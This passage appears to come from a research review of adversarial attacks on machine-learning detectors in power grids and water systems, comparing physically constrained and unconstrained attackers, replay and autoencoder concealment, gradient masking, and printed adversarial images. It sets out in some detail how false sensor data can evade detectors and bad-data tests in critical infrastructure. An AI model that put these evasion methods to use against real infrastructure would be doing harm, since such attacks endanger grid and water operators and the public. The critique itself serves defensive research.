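Besides the supreme attacker, Li and colleagues tested four constrained attackers. All four can change only the compromised sensors and must obey the physical rules and the time limit. They differ in what they can see:

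| Attacker | Sees the defender's detector | Sees the uncompromised sensors |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes |
| Gray-box 1 | No | Yes |
| Gray-box 2 | Yes | No |
| Black-box | No | No |

An attacker who cannot see the detector uses the surrogate, and one who cannot see the other sensors searches for a single change that works for many plausible readings from those sensors.

The paper scores each attack by its detection rate, its computing time and the size of the injected data, measured as the Euclidean length of the change to the original readings. A larger change counts as a better attack.

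Larger remaining false data makes for a better attack, because an attacker can always evade a detector by cancelling the original false data. That would be a perfect attack if scored by detection rate alone, even though the operator would see the true state of the grid. Li (2021) makes a similar point about energy theft in *Towards Secure Deep Neural Networks for Cyber-Physical Systems*. A thief who hacks a smart meter wants the total reported consumption to be low, and has no reason to keep the false readings close to the true ones.

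### Detection rates hide a gap that injection sizes reveal

The next table gives the results for the supreme, white-box and black-box attackers. The percentages in brackets are each attacker's injection as a share of the supreme attacker's in the same case.

| Case | Detected: supreme | Detected: white-box | Detected: black-box | Injected: supreme | Injected: white-box | Injected: black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
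| Grid, 10 meters | 0% | 0% | 14.4% | 4,077 | 2,528 (62%) | 1,843 (45%) |
| Grid, 13 meters | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 8,404 | 4,984 (59%) | 4,787 (57%) |
| Grid, 15 meters | 0% | 0% | 28.1% | 7,979 | 7,029 (88%) | 9,079 (114%) |
| Water, 2 meters | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 3.24 | 0.74 (23%) | 0.31 (10%) |
| Water, 5 meters | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.85 | 0.75 (26%) | 0.34 (12%) |
| Water, 7 meters | 0% | 2% | 1.1% | 4.31 | 1.05 (24%) | 0.41 (10%) |

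The white-box attacker has the same knowledge as the supreme attacker, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of the physical rules. Li and colleagues found equal detection rates for the two attackers in five of the six cases and a difference of two percentage points in the sixth. The amount of false data injected differed more. The white-box attacker injected only 59% to 88% as much as the supreme attacker in the grid, and 23% to 26% as much in the water system.

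Two attackers that evade the detector every time both have a detection rate of zero, but the size of their injections can still distinguish them.

The constrained attacks were also slower. The white-box attack took seven to eight times as long as the supreme attack in the grid and four to eight times as long in the water system. The slowest attack, the black-box attack on seven water meters, took 0.45 seconds.

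### Why the injection gap is not a price for physics alone

Li and colleagues attribute the smaller injections in the water system to the strict rules linking the flow meters. This is plausible for the five-meter attacker, who has to keep Meters 401 and 501 almost equal. It is harder to accept for the two-meter attacker, who injected the smallest share of the three, 23%. This attacker's only rule is that Meter 301 cannot exceed Meter 201, and raising Meter 201 while lowering Meter 301 never breaks it.

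The grid raises a similar problem because its physical relations are linear equalities, which limit the direction of an attack but not its size. The detector can limit the size, since it may flag the attack again if the attack becomes too large.

Some of the supreme attacker's advantage could also come from making larger changes than it needs to fool the model. The constrained search stops as soon as the model it is attacking makes a mistake, even if a larger injection would also have worked. The paper does not give the supreme attacker's step size or stopping rule. In the earlier two-reading detector, a change of length 0.4 was enough to stop the alarm, but one step of length 1 in the same direction would also stop it and would count as an attack two and a half times as large.

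It is also unclear which sensors the supreme attacker may change. If it could change all 46 grid meters, each by about as much as the white-box attacker changes each of ten, its injection would be √(46/10), or 2.1, times as large even if physical laws made no difference. The actual ratio was 1.6. The same calculation also gives more than the actual ratio for 13 and 15 meters. In the water system, it gives less than the actual ratio in all three cases. With 25 sensors against five, for example, it gives 2.2, and the actual ratio was 3.8.

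A final problem is that part of the supreme attacker's injection may not mislead anyone. At the junction with three ammeters, the attacker who ignored Kirchhoff's law changed the readings by (1, −1, 1). When the operator fits currents to these readings by least squares, the change splits into two parts:

(1, −1, 1) = (0.67, −0.67, 1.33) + (0.33, −0.33, −0.33).

The first part of the false data obeys Kirchhoff's law and shifts the operator's estimate. The second part violates Kirchhoff's law, so it doesn't affect the estimate but adds to the residual that the bad-data test checks. Euclidean length includes both parts, so the table credits the supreme attacker with false data that would only help the operator detect the attack.

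For these reasons, the 59% to 88% and the 23% to 26% are best read as evidence that the attacks differed in a way the detection rates did not reflect. They do not measure how much an attacker would lose if physical laws were the only difference. A cleaner test would give both attackers the same compromised sensors, step size and stopping rule, and measure the error in the operator's estimate.

### What missing knowledge cost

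Each of the two gray-box attackers is missing one thing the white-box attacker can see, so we can compare how much each loss weakens the attacker. Injection is again measured as a share of the supreme attacker's injection.

| Case | No access to detector: detected | No access to detector: injected | No access to other sensors: detected | No access to other sensors: injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
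| Grid, 10 meters | 21.1% | 59% | 0% | 55% |
| Grid, 13 meters | 48.9% | 64% | 5.4% | 58% |
| Grid, 15 meters | 30.0% | 114% | 8.1% | 83% |
| Water, 2 meters | 0% | 16% | 1.0% | 16% |
| Water, 5 meters | 53.2% | 16% | 1.2% | 22% |
| Water, 7 meters | 89.3% | 19% | 1.3% | 20% |

Losing access to the detector usually mattered more than losing access to the other sensors. Detection rates reached 89.3% for attackers who had to rely on a surrogate, while they never exceeded 8.1% for attackers who could see the detector but not the other sensors. By detection rate, keeping the model secret protected the system more than physical laws did in these experiments. But that protection was unreliable. The black-box attacker lacked both kinds of access, yet the detector caught it less often than gray-box 1 in five of the six cases.

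The black-box results also depend on a threshold, λ, that the attacker chooses. The search for a single change stops once the share of plausible inputs that the surrogate classifies correctly falls below λ. In the water system, Li and colleagues found that raising λ, which lets the search stop sooner, made detection more likely.

Li and colleagues also found that compromising more sensors did not always help the attacker, which they attributed to the extra constraints that come with extra sensors. An optimal attacker could avoid that problem by leaving the extra sensors alone. The cases are also not directly comparable, because each used a separate test set with the false data in different sensors.

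### An attack that learned the rules from data

Li and colleagues used a second baseline, Erba and colleagues' method for making altered readings look normal. It passes the readings through an autoencoder (a neural network trained to reproduce normal data) instead of working from equations.

On the grid, the detector caught none of the method's readings, but more than 90% of them broke the physical constraints, so the bad-data test would have removed them. The method's injections were also small, between 14% and 26% of the supreme attacker's. In the water system, the detector caught 85% to 88% of the method's readings, and the largest injection was only 0.184.

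Li and colleagues point out that even their black-box attack did better in the water system than the method of Erba and colleagues. Gray-box 1 is a closer comparison, because in both cases the attacker can see every sensor but not the detector. The method of Erba and colleagues did clearly worse than gray-box 1 with two and five water meters and about the same with seven, where the detector caught 88.4% of that method's readings and 89.3% of gray-box 1's.

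The supreme attacker's 0% detection rate in the grid experiment, like the autoencoder's, counts only what the classifier detects. A detection rate for the whole system would also have to count the readings that the bad-data test rejects.

### Feature-space and feasible attacks on different testbeds

Five years later, Hoque and colleagues tested both unconstrained and physically feasible attacks, but on different systems. Readers could easily mistake the difference in results for the effect of the constraints.

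In the power-grid experiment, the unconstrained attacks were run on recordings that pair electrical measurements with network traffic. The recordings were divided into 1,529 half-second windows, each with 22 physical features and 12 network features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified each window as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack.

The experiments mainly use macro-F1 to score the detector. The F1 score for one class combines precision, the share of windows labeled as that class that belong to it, with recall, the share of windows in the class that the detector finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all classes, and a perfect detector scores 1.

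The first three attackers in the table could change only the physical features, and the fourth could change all 34. None could change a feature by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

| Attack | Macro-F1, ordinary detector | Macro-F1 after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| PGD on a surrogate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive, querying the detector | 0.67 | 0.82 |
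| Adaptive, network features included | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Without an attack, the ordinary detector scored 0.96. PGD did no better than random search, which Hoque and colleagues put down to gradient masking.

The last two rows can be validly compared because they use the same detector, data and budget per feature. The score is 0.33 higher when the attacker can change only the physical features than when it can also change the network features. This difference measures how much the attacker gains from controlling more features, but not the effect of having to obey the laws of physics, since neither attacker had to.

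The starting score of 0.96 is also inflated, because Hoque and colleagues shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test data. The detector had therefore often trained on windows recorded just before or after the ones it had to classify. When they trained on the first three quarters of each recording and tested on the last quarter, the score was 0.80 even without an attack.

For the feasible attacks, they simulated a 14-bus grid using the linear DC model. They trained another random forest on 1,200 normal states and 1,200 states with false data of the form Hc, which satisfies the grid's equations. The attacker then chose the state error c with an evolution strategy, a search that needs no gradients:

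1. Generate a set of candidate errors by randomly altering the current one.
2. Compute the false readings that each candidate produces, and ask the forest how likely they are to be an attack.
3. Keep the candidate that looks least like an attack, reduce the size of the random alterations, and repeat for eight generations.

Every candidate is physically valid in this model because the search changes only c, and the equations produce the readings. The attack lowered macro-F1 from 0.97 to 0.33.

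Comparing this with the feature-space result, a fall from 0.96 to 0.34, does not show that requiring physical feasibility leaves the attacker equally effective. The two results come from different data, different detectors and attackers with different limits, so the comparison does not meet the condition that both attackers face the same model.

Equal macro-F1 scores mean different things in the two-class and six-class problems. The 14-bus detector has two classes of equal size. If it labelled everything normal, it would score 0.67 on the normal class and zero on the attack class, for a macro-F1 of 0.33. The feasible attack therefore made the detector about as useful as one that never raises an alarm. In the six-class problem, labelling every window normal would score only about 0.06, so a detector that scores 0.34 still distinguishes some of the classes.

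The feasible result has its own weakness, because the attack sets an upper limit on c but no lower limit, so the search can shrink the false data toward zero. A second version of the experiment avoids this by requiring the attacker to cause a fixed error in one part of the state. It uses a grid where some branches have no meters. The detector had a macro-F1 of 0.89 before the attack, but under attack it found only 26% of the false data. Retraining it on feasible attacks raised this to 53% but lowered its macro-F1 on unattacked data to 0.84.

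Hoque and colleagues conclude that the damage in their worst-case tests is not an artifact of letting the attacker ignore physics. The second experiment supports a modest version of this claim, since an attacker who obeys the DC equations can still defeat an undefended detector. But it does not measure how much the equations hindered the attacker, because the paper reports no attack on the 14-bus detector without the equations and under a comparable limit.

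### Passing one physical test does not satisfy every other

An attacker may also use simpler equations than the operator does. A bad-data test based on the full AC equations can detect false data built from the DC model, so Hoque and colleagues also built attacks from the AC equations. One such attack shifted a voltage angle in the estimated state by 4° and left the test statistic unchanged at 43.6.

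But the operator also knows how the grid normally behaves. Loads vary in regular ways, so the grid's normal states occupy a small region of the states that the equations allow. Hoque and colleagues learned this region from normal data and measured how far outside it each estimated state lay. On the 14-bus grid, an attack that obeyed every AC equation still crossed the alarm threshold once it shifted the angle by about 0.36°.

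An attacker can respond by introducing the error slowly. On a larger, 118-bus grid, the new test caught all 50 attacks at each tested rate of 0.05° per step or faster, but only 48% of those that grew by 0.02° per step. A constraint gap for a power grid therefore depends on which tests the attacker has to pass. An attacker who needs to pass only the residual test has far more attacks available than one who must also imitate normal operation.

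### When breaking the rules makes an attack easier to catch

Two other publications from 2026 compare attacks that ignore the physics of the grid with attacks designed to respect it. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* describes an experiment with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. A larger budget quickly made the attack more successful against an image classifier while hardly changing the picture. Against a detector of false data in a power grid, success stayed low as the budget grew, and the bad-data residual kept rising and crossed the alarm threshold before the attack fooled the detector reliably.

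Attacks adapted from Carlini and Wagner's method can get past both checks, but doing so reduces the damage they cause, much like the smaller injections in *ConAML*. Researchers measure this loss with the change of attack intensity, a score that is close to one when the altered attack keeps the effect of the original false data. In the *Technical Report*, attacks that evade detection more often generally score lower.

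Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. They simulated a 300-bus grid with a year of real hourly demand from PJM, a US transmission organization, and placed sensors at 87 buses. The attacker controlled 10%, 30%, 60% or all of these sensors. They tested eight attacks against ten machine-learning detectors, each set to raise false alarms on about 5% of normal readings.

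One of the eight, the basic iterative method (BIM), is a form of PGD. It follows a surrogate's gradient and changes the reported power at compromised buses without adjusting the voltages or line flows. Islam and colleagues' attack, PCGAN, first learns from past readings how power varies with voltage. It then trains one neural network to generate false data that roughly follows these relationships, while a second network tries to tell the false data from normal data.

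The table gives the share of attacks that each test missed, averaged over the four levels of access.

| Test | BIM, ignores physics | PCGAN, follows learned physics |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten detectors | 57.1% | 84.3% |
| Graph network without physical checks | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| The same network with physical checks | 11.8% | 81.5% |
| Bad-data test on the largest residual | 33.9% | 86.0% |

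The middle rows are the most informative because they compare the detector with and without a measure of how well the readings fit the AC equations. Without that measure, the detector missed a slightly larger share of BIM attacks, which ignored physics, than of PCGAN attacks. Adding the measure cut the share of BIM attacks it missed by 78 percentage points, but the share of PCGAN attacks by only five. A feature-space attack tested on a detector that never checks the physics can therefore look far more dangerous than it would be in a control room.

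This is compatible with the proof that the best unconstrained attack is at least as strong as every constrained one. BIM is not a supreme attacker, since it has no access to the detectors it has to fool, and it changes fewer kinds of reading than PCGAN does. A supreme attacker with full access to the physics-checking network could choose consistent readings whenever they helped.

Islam and colleagues also measured damage by adding up the errors in the operator's estimate of demand at every bus and dividing by total demand. PCGAN caused an average error of 22.3%, or about 4.1 gigawatts. When they multiplied the error by the share of attacks that the detectors missed, PCGAN averaged 18.7% and BIM 2.7%. Two other methods, which generated false readings without using the real readings at that moment, caused errors of 150% and 190%, but the detectors caught most of their attacks.

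As the attacker's control grew from 10% of the sensors to all of them, PCGAN's error rose from 16.1% to 30.6%. The share of attacks that the detectors missed first rose from 82.4% to 88.6%, then fell to 78.3% when the attacker controlled every sensor. PCGAN satisfies the AC equations only approximately, and about one attack in six failed the standard bad-data test. Its results therefore mix feasible and infeasible attacks, so they don't show what an attacker who satisfies the equations exactly would achieve.

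## Why weaker attackers sometimes beat the computed baseline

In theory, the best possible attack for an attacker with more knowledge and freedom is at least as effective as the best one for a weaker attacker. But experiments report the attack that an algorithm found, scored by a measure the researchers chose, so a weaker attacker can score higher. This happened in several experiments on power grids and water systems, mainly because the stronger attack was not designed to maximize the quantity being measured or because its search failed to find the best attack.

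### When the measure is not what the attack maximizes

In Li and colleagues' power-grid experiment with 15 compromised meters, the black-box attacker injected false data with a Euclidean length of 9,079, compared with 7,979 for the supreme attacker.

The supreme attacker follows the gradient of the classifier's loss, which does not reward large injections. Suppose an attacker at the junction has raised the readings of Meters 1 and 3 by one ampere each, and the gradient points toward lowering Meter 3. Lowering it by one ampere may fool the classifier, but it also shrinks the injection from a length of 1.41 to 1.

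An attacker who doesn't know the model can end up making a larger injection than one who does, or can fail to evade the detector. In the two-reading detector, the score is 2, and an attacker who knows this needs a change of length 0.4. Suppose another attacker trains a surrogate that has the same weights but gives a score of 3. This attacker keeps changing the readings until the surrogate's score reaches zero, at a length of 0.6. If the change adds to the false data already in the readings, this attacker evades the detector with a larger injection than the informed attacker's. If the surrogate had given a score of 1, the attacker would have stopped at 0.2, and the alarm would still be sounding.

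The 15-meter results fit this pattern, since the detector caught 28.1% of the black-box attacker's readings and none of the supreme attacker's. Multiplying each injection by the share of readings that went undetected reduces the black-box attacker's 9,079 to about 6,530, which puts the supreme attacker ahead again. This calculation assumes that detected and undetected injections were about equally large. It also doesn't guarantee that the supreme attacker will always lead, because that attacker did not maximize this product either. To get a baseline for injected damage, a researcher would have to maximize damage subject to evading the detector.

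### A search that stops too soon

The other reversal in *ConAML* is harder to explain away because it concerns detection, which both attackers were trying to avoid. Both attackers compromised seven water meters and used the same surrogate model, but one could see all 25 sensors, while the black-box attacker could see only the seven it had compromised. The detector caught 89.3% of the better-informed attacker's readings and 1.14% of the black-box attacker's. With five compromised meters, the figures were 53.2% and 2.3%.

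The better-informed attacker could have ignored the extra readings and run the black-box search, so its own search must have been poor. The stopping rule is a likely cause, although I infer this from the algorithms and Li and colleagues did not test it. Their constrained search ends as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the readings, so an attacker who can see every sensor stops just past the surrogate's boundary. The operator's model has a slightly different boundary, so the same readings may still set off the alarm.

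The black-box attacker has to find one change that fools the surrogate for many plausible values of the unseen sensors. Suppose three such values would require changes of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 in the same direction. The attacker then needs a change of 0.45 to cover all three. If the true value is the middle one, the better-informed attacker knows this and stops at 0.35. If fooling the operator's model takes a change of 0.4, the detector catches the better-informed attacker but misses the black-box attacker.

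Two details support this explanation. In the water system, detection became more likely when Li and colleagues let the black-box search stop sooner. The black-box attacker also left less false data in the readings, 0.411 against 0.835, as we would expect if its search had undone more of the original anomaly. But the size of the injection can't be the only factor, because the white-box attacker left 1.05 and the detector caught only 2% of its readings.

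Alternatively, a change that works for many sets of readings may depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities, and so transfer better to the operator's model even if it goes no further past the boundary. Making the better-informed attacker continue until the surrogate is wrong by a set margin could test this. If the detector still caught most of the readings, the stopping rule would not explain why the weaker attacker did better.

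The white-box attacker's 2% is slightly worse than the black-box attacker's 1.14%. With 1,000 test records, the difference is about nine records, which could easily be due to chance.

### Replaying old readings

Erba and colleagues found a case in which a weaker attacker beat the baseline without using a surrogate. The attacker has already disrupted a water system, for example by switching pumps, and wants to hide this by sending normal-looking readings to the control center. Unlike someone injecting false data into a power grid, this attacker doesn't need the readings to convey a particular falsehood, so overwriting all of them with old ones works.

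The detector is an autoencoder trained on normal operation. Its error is the average squared difference between the current readings and its reproduction of them. Readings that follow the usual relationships give a small error. The alarm sounds when the error, averaged over the last few time steps, exceeds a threshold. The detector's designers set this threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on normal data.

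Erba and colleagues compared three ways of hiding an attack:

- Replay: the attacker sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. This requires no knowledge of the detector.
- White-box search: the attacker finds the sensor with the largest error, tries other values from its normal range, keeps the best one and repeats until the error is below the threshold.
- Learning-based attack: the attacker trains a separate autoencoder on normal readings and uses it to make the current ones look normal. This also requires no access to the detector.

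The experiments used BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated water distribution network with 43 sensors, and WADI, a dataset from a physical testbed with 82. The table shows the detector's recall, the share of time steps under attack that it flagged, when the attacker could change every sensor.

| Dataset | No concealment | Replay | White-box search | Learning-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
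| WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

On BATADAL, the white-box attacker, who knew every parameter of the detector, did worse than a replay attacker who knew nothing about it. The white-box attacker could set all 43 readings, so it could have submitted the replayed ones and reduced recall to zero. Recall was 0.14 under the white-box attack because the search failed to find an optimal attack.

The search changes one sensor at a time, which works badly when sensors depend on one another. Suppose two meters, u and v, should agree and should both read about 5, and the detector's error is

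10(u − v)² + (u − 5)² + (v − 5)².

Both meters now read 8, which gives an error of 18, and the alarm sounds when the error exceeds 1. Replaying a normal pair of readings, 5 and 5, brings the error to zero at once. An attacker who changes one reading at a time first lowers u to 7.73, which only reduces the error to 17.2. Lowering u further would increase the error because the two meters would disagree too much. The attacker then lowers v a little, then u again, and needs 16 such changes in total to stop the alarm.

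Erba and colleagues limited their search on BATADAL to 200 changes and stopped it after 15 without improvement. They chose these limits to balance evasion against computing time, and noted that their attacks were not necessarily optimal. The search took 2.28 seconds on average, while BATADAL's sensors report every 15 minutes, so an attacker on that system would have time to search for much longer.

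Replay lost its advantage when the attacker controlled only some of the sensors. The next table shows recall on BATADAL, where the detector's recall without concealment was 0.60.

| Sensors controlled | Replay | White-box search | Learning-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 35 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
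| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

With 25 sensors, replay made the attack much easier to detect than doing nothing, because the replayed readings agreed with one another but contradicted the live readings from the other 18 sensors. At the junction, replaying an old reading of 8 on Meter 1 while the other meters show 6 and 4 breaks Kirchhoff's law, but replaying old readings on all three meters does not.

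Which sensors the attacker controls matters as well as how many. For the table, Erba and colleagues applied replay to the sensors that the white-box search changed most often, which may not suit replay. When the attacker controlled all the sensors connected to one industrial controller, replay reduced recall on BATADAL to 0.36, close to the 0.34 of the other two attacks. Those sensors may depend mainly on one another, so replaying them together would create fewer contradictions. On WADI, replay was much weaker than the white-box search with one controller, with recall of 0.64 compared with 0.12.

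The learning-based attack did not improve steadily with more sensors either. On BATADAL, the detector's recall was 0.24 when the attacker controlled eight sensors and 0.38 with 20, although an attacker with 20 could have left 12 of them unchanged. On WADI, recall was 0.29 with two sensors and 0.31 with all 82. A plausible reason is that the attacker's autoencoder generates readings for every sensor, but the attacker can send only those for the sensors it controls. The detector then sees a mixture of generated and live readings, and some mixtures are more consistent than others.

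More data did not always help the attacker. On WADI, attackers who trained on a random quarter of the normal data reduced recall to 0.24 on average, while the attacker with all the data reduced it only to 0.31. Erba and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder generalized better from less data because the small plant's operation is repetitive.

### A little knowledge of the grid

Hoque and colleagues found that an attacker with partial knowledge of a power grid was easier to detect than one with none. On a simulated 14-bus grid, they varied how much of the false data the attacker could make consistent with the grid's equations. The attacker with no knowledge changed the reading of a single branch, while the attacker who knew the whole grid produced false data that left the bad-data residual unchanged. The attackers in between were the easiest to detect because they changed many readings and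 got some of them wrong.

We can reproduce this at the junction, ignoring noise. An attacker who knows nothing about the circuit raises Meter 1 by one ampere, which gives a residual of length 0.58. A second attacker also raises Meter 1 by one ampere and knows that Meter 3 has to change too, but has the direction of its current wrong and lowers it by one ampere. The readings now violate Kirchhoff's law by two amperes, and the residual doubles to 1.15. An attacker who knows the circuit raises both meters by one ampere and leaves no residual.

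In the experiment, the attacker with partial knowledge used a method designed for someone with a complete map. They could instead have changed only Meter 1, or kept to a part of the grid whose equations they were sure of, so the result does not contradict the rule that an optimal attacker can ignore information.

### Gradients that mislead

Gradient masking can make the strongest attacker look weak. Suppose the two-reading detector rounds each reading to the nearest 0.1 before calculating its score. A very small change to a reading now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and FGSM and PGD leave the readings unchanged. But the detector is no safer, because lowering both readings by 0.3 still lowers the score by 2.1, enough to stop the alarm.

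Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this problem in published image defenses in 2018. Some defenses contained steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so the gradient varied from run to run, or used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Seven of the nine defenses they examined relied on one of these effects, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They therefore treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a sign of a broken evaluation.

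Masking can also arise without anyone intending it as a defense. XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, has a flat output almost everywhere because the output changes only when a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* compares two black-box attacks on XGBoost classifiers. ZOO estimates the gradient by nudging each feature and recording the change in loss. Square Attack is the random search that AutoAttack also uses. The table gives each classifier's accuracy averaged over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

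| Data | Average accuracy under ZOO | Average accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 0.980 | 0.362 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 0.886 | 0.299 |
| Internet-of-things traffic (NF-ToN-IoT) | 0.973 | 0.460 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 0.997 | 0.438 |

A tester who ran only ZOO would conclude that the phishing classifier was almost immune to attack. ZOO had enough computing time, making 980 queries per input at each budget on the phishing data, compared with 150 for Square Attack. In a separate test on these data, increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 did not change the result. ZOO did somewhat better against random forests, which have smoother outputs because they average their trees.

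In feature-space tests by Hoque and colleagues, random search (0.79) nearly tied with PGD (0.80). They attribute this to gradient masking, but they computed PGD on a surrogate, so the attack may have transferred badly to the random forest. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than a white-box attack losing to a black-box one on the same model. Under either explanation, the PGD result understated the danger, since an attack that queried the forest directly lowered the score to 0.67.

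Evidence from 2025 suggests that gradient attacks on language models can likewise lose to other kinds of search.

A badly chosen step size can weaken an attack even when the gradients are sound. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ten steps of PGD did less damage to a neural network than the single step of FGSM. On the UNSW-NB15 network traffic, average accuracy was 0.713 under FGSM and 0.761 under PGD with steps of 0.01. Ten steps of that size can move a feature by at most 0.1, while the budgets went up to 0.3, so PGD could not use most of the larger budgets. The paper attributes the result to clipping at small budgets, but the limit on total movement is a simpler explanation. With steps of 0.02, accuracy under PGD was 0.724, still higher than under FGSM. With steps of 0.05, which could cover the whole budget, it fell to 0.679, lower than under FGSM.

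### Making the baseline harder to beat

One remedy is to adapt the attack to the defense. If a detector rounds its readings, the attacker can run it unchanged but calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding. In the example above, this recovers the original weights, 3 and 4, and the attack works again. If the detector uses decision trees, the attacker can use a search that needs no gradient. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that a fixed collection such as AutoAttack may miss a weakness that an expert would find with an attack built for that defense. They describe an extension, Adaptive AutoAttack, that automates some of this work by choosing a basic attack, then a loss function and other components.

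Another remedy is to run several algorithms and keep the worst result for each input, as AutoAttack already does. Suppose attack A fools a detector on 40 of 100 inputs and attack B fools it on 30, with 10 inputs in common. Accuracy is 60% under A and 70% under B, but an attacker who can use both fools the detector on 60 inputs, which lowers accuracy to 40%.

Sheatsley and colleagues' Pareto Ensemble Attack is a less demanding baseline because it selects one attack for each budget rather than for each input. In this example, it would select A and give 60%. Sheatsley and colleagues use the ensemble mainly to compare attacks. They plot the model's accuracy under each of their 576 attacks at each budget, then rank the attacks by the area between their curves and the ensemble's, with the smallest area ranked highest.

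They chose this measure because a single accuracy target can be misleading. On MNIST, their version of DeepFool reduced accuracy steeply with almost no budget but never brought it below 1%. A ranking by the budget needed to get below 1% would count it as a failure. By that ranking, the best of the 192 attacks designed for Euclidean distance needed half the budget of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which came 69th. Familiar attacks are therefore not necessarily the strongest available, even on the data researchers developed them for.

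The choice of attacks also has to fit the model and the data. When Sheatsley and colleagues ranked attacks on MNIST by Euclidean distance, the ten best against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. A tester who picks an attack using an undefended detector and reuses it after hardening may think the defense is strong when the attack is poorly suited to the hardened model. Rankings carried over better between similar kinds of data. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacks that did well on one network-intrusion dataset also did well on another, while the rankings for CIFAR-10 didn't match those for any other dataset.

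The supreme attacker can also start its search from the constrained attacker's solution. If the search keeps the best input it has found, it will do at least as well as the constrained attack on the quantity it maximizes. This does more than copy the constrained attacker's successes into the supreme attacker's score, because the search can also succeed on inputs where the constrained attack narrowly failed. On BATADAL, replay reduced the detector's recall to zero, so a white-box search that started from the replayed readings would have matched that result before changing anything.

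This start should supplement random ones, because a gradient search that uses it alone may stay near the constrained solution and miss a much better attack elsewhere. The measured constraint gap would then be close to zero, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the physical laws offer no protection.

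## The same comparison for camera images, tabular data and software

Attackers outside power grids and water plants face other restrictions. To fool a camera system, an attacker has to change an object so that a photograph of it misleads the model. A false credit or network record has to be one that could exist, and altered malware still has to run. Researchers have compared unrestricted and restricted attackers in these settings, but few comparisons give both attackers the same model, budget and goal.

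### What a camera does to a digital attack

A digital attacker edits the image file that the classifier receives, while a physical attacker edits something in front of the camera that produces the file. Printers reproduce colors inaccurately, and cameras add noise and cut off very bright light. At a greater distance, the altered area covers fewer pixels and fine patterns blend together. A change in viewing angle stretches the pattern, and a change in lighting alters its brightness. *AdvScene* (2026), which tests one fixed printed pattern from many viewpoints in a reconstruction of a real scene, lists much the same obstacles.

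*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) represents everything that alters the image in a physical attack as a single function d. The classifier computes f(x + δ) in a digital attack and f(d(x + δ)) in a physical one.

A budget of e keeps x + δ within e of the original image, but d(x + δ) can be much further away because the camera also shifts, dims and blurs the picture. The two attackers' feasible sets are therefore not nested, even when both have the same budget for δ. A strict baseline would let the supreme attacker edit the photograph itself, by at least as much as the printed change can alter it. The experiments below instead compare results on the digital file with results on the photograph, so the digital results are only approximate bounds.

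### The printed photographs of 2016

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made the first such comparison in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered ImageNet photographs using full knowledge of the classifier, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They held the phone roughly straight in normal indoor light, and software cropped the pictures. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images.

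They tried three attacks. The fast method is FGSM, and the basic iterative method is a form of PGD. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but toward the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Unaltered file | Unaltered photograph | Altered file | Altered photograph |
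|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The least-likely-class method reduced accuracy the most on the files and the least on the photographs. With a budget of 4, it cut accuracy on the files to 9.8%, but accuracy on the photographs was 75.8%, almost the same as the 76.8% for photographs of unaltered images.

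Kurakin and colleagues also measured a destruction rate, which is the share of images that the classifier got right again in the photograph, among those it got right before the attack and wrong after it. The rate was 12.5% for the fast method, 40.4% for the basic iterative method and 72.2% for the least-likely-class method. They suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy.

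Tests with artificial changes to the images support this. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks.

The iterative methods still often failed in photographs of images on which the digital attack had worked especially well. When the researchers kept only images that the classifier got wrong in digital form with at least 80% confidence, it correctly classified 87.5% of the least-likely-class photographs, compared with 60.0% for random images. For the fast method, the same selection cut accuracy to 5.1%.

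In each row of the table, the digital and physical attacks have the same images, budget and goal, but the attacker never took the camera into account. The rise from 1.0% to 60.0% is therefore partly due to printing and partly due to using an attack that the researchers had designed for digital files.

### Searching over many views at once

An attacker who expects the camera to change the picture can include those changes in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of likely changes, such as rotations, shifts and changes of light, and looks for an altered image x′ that does well on average:

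maximize E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖t(x′) − t(x)‖] over x′.

Here t is a random change from the chosen range, E is the average over such changes, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The second term penalizes visible differences, with weight λ. At each step, the attacker draws some random changes, computes the gradient through each, and moves along the average gradient.
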